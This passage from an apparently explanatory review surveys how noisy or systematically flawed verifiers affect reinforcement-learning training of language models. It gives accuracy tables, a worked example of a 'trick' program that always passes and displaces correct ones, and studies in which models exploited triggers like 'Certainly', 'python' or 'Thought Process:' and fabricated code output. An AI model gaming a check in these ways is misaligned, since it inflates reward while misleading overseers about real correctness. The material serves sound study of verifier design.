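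El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that random errors do lower the final accuracy when this penalty is used. Training stops making progress when the incentive to be correct balances the penalty, and a noisy check weakens that incentive. For one fairly strong penalty (β = 1 in their formula) and a starting accuracy of 10%, accuracy settles at about 45% with a perfect check and 36% with the example test. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their equations, so the two theories don't conflict.

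The actual losses vary enormously between models. El Mansouri and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and got these accuracies:

| Model and benchmark | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

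At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27. Some of this may come from the training set-up, which didn't limit the size of individual updates in the usual way. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the limit in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting each reward by subtracting FPR and dividing by J, much like the Rogan–Gladen correction. With an existing reward model as the check, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. If J is fixed and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction only enlarges every reward difference relative to the penalty. It adds no information about which outputs are correct, so weakening the penalty might work just as well.

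Gupta and Joshi's review includes two results that J doesn't explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was 0.4, while Qwen2.5-7B learned well even with 40% flipped. Random rewards, for which J is zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards, but Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have been trained on the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text.

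### When one kind of wrong output always passes

The strongest objection to relying on J is that real checks often make systematic errors. A test suite misses the same bug every time, and a judge may accept any answer that opens with a certain phrase. Training can then make the wrong outputs that the check passes more common.

Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and pass 90% of the time. Another 1% use a trick that always passes, and the remaining 89% are ordinary wrong programs that pass 9% of the time. The overall FPR is 10% and J is 0.8, the same as for the example test. Now let each round of training multiply each group's share by its pass rate, as repeated filtering does when the model imitates its data perfectly:

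| Rounds | Correct | Trick | Other wrong programs | J on current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 44% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 82% | 10% | 7% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 87% | 12% | 1% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | under 1% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | under 1% | −0.10 |

Training removes the ordinary wrong programs first, so it initially looks successful. But the trick passes more often than correct programs do, so it eventually replaces them. If correct programs always passed too, the ratio between them and the trick would stay the same, and accuracy would stop rising at 91%. For training to keep favouring correct outputs, TPR must exceed the pass rate of every kind of wrong output the model can produce, not just their average.

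Hou's format-only check shows that a positive J isn't always enough. Correct answers passed slightly more often than wrong ones, but a wrong answer in the right format always passed. After training, 97% of answers had the right format, but the gain in accuracy was only 16% to 30% of the gain from training on accurate verdicts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such errors while training models on decimal arithmetic. One version of the check passed any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with accurate verdicts, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. Models that learned to say "Certainly" mostly still did the arithmetic properly, while those trained with the "python" error wrote code they couldn't run and made up its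 output.

These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become common in the model's outputs. The check's initial error rate didn't predict the outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when very few wrong answers passed at first, and one check did less harm than another that had a strictly lower error rate.

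Systematic false fails were less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the check rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model switched to another format and reached nearly the same accuracy as with a perfect check. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

A systematic error in the check seems to do serious harm only if the model being trained can find it and reproduce it. Gupta and Joshi find this distinction across the studies they review. With one language-model judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. But inadequate tests for the programming benchmark MBPP inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on other problems, and the share of false passes didn't grow over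 800 steps. The evidence is rather narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

A model can also get worse when the check passes every correct output, because an update that favours one output changes the probabilities of others. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that wrong outputs become a larger share of those that pass when updates that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour accepted wrong outputs even more. The effect is stronger when the share of wrong outputs is already large. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all outputs that are both correct and passing falls from 40% to 36%, even though the reward rises throughout.

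No one can tell from the training record, however long it is, whether the accepted outputs are correct, because it contains only the outputs and their verdicts, which would be the same either way. Moya and colleagues therefore label some accepted outputs as correct or incorrect and use the labels to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness.

Occasional accurate verdicts can also help, but countering a harmful trigger may require many of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate check on every tenth step was enough to delay training that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse took an accurate check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
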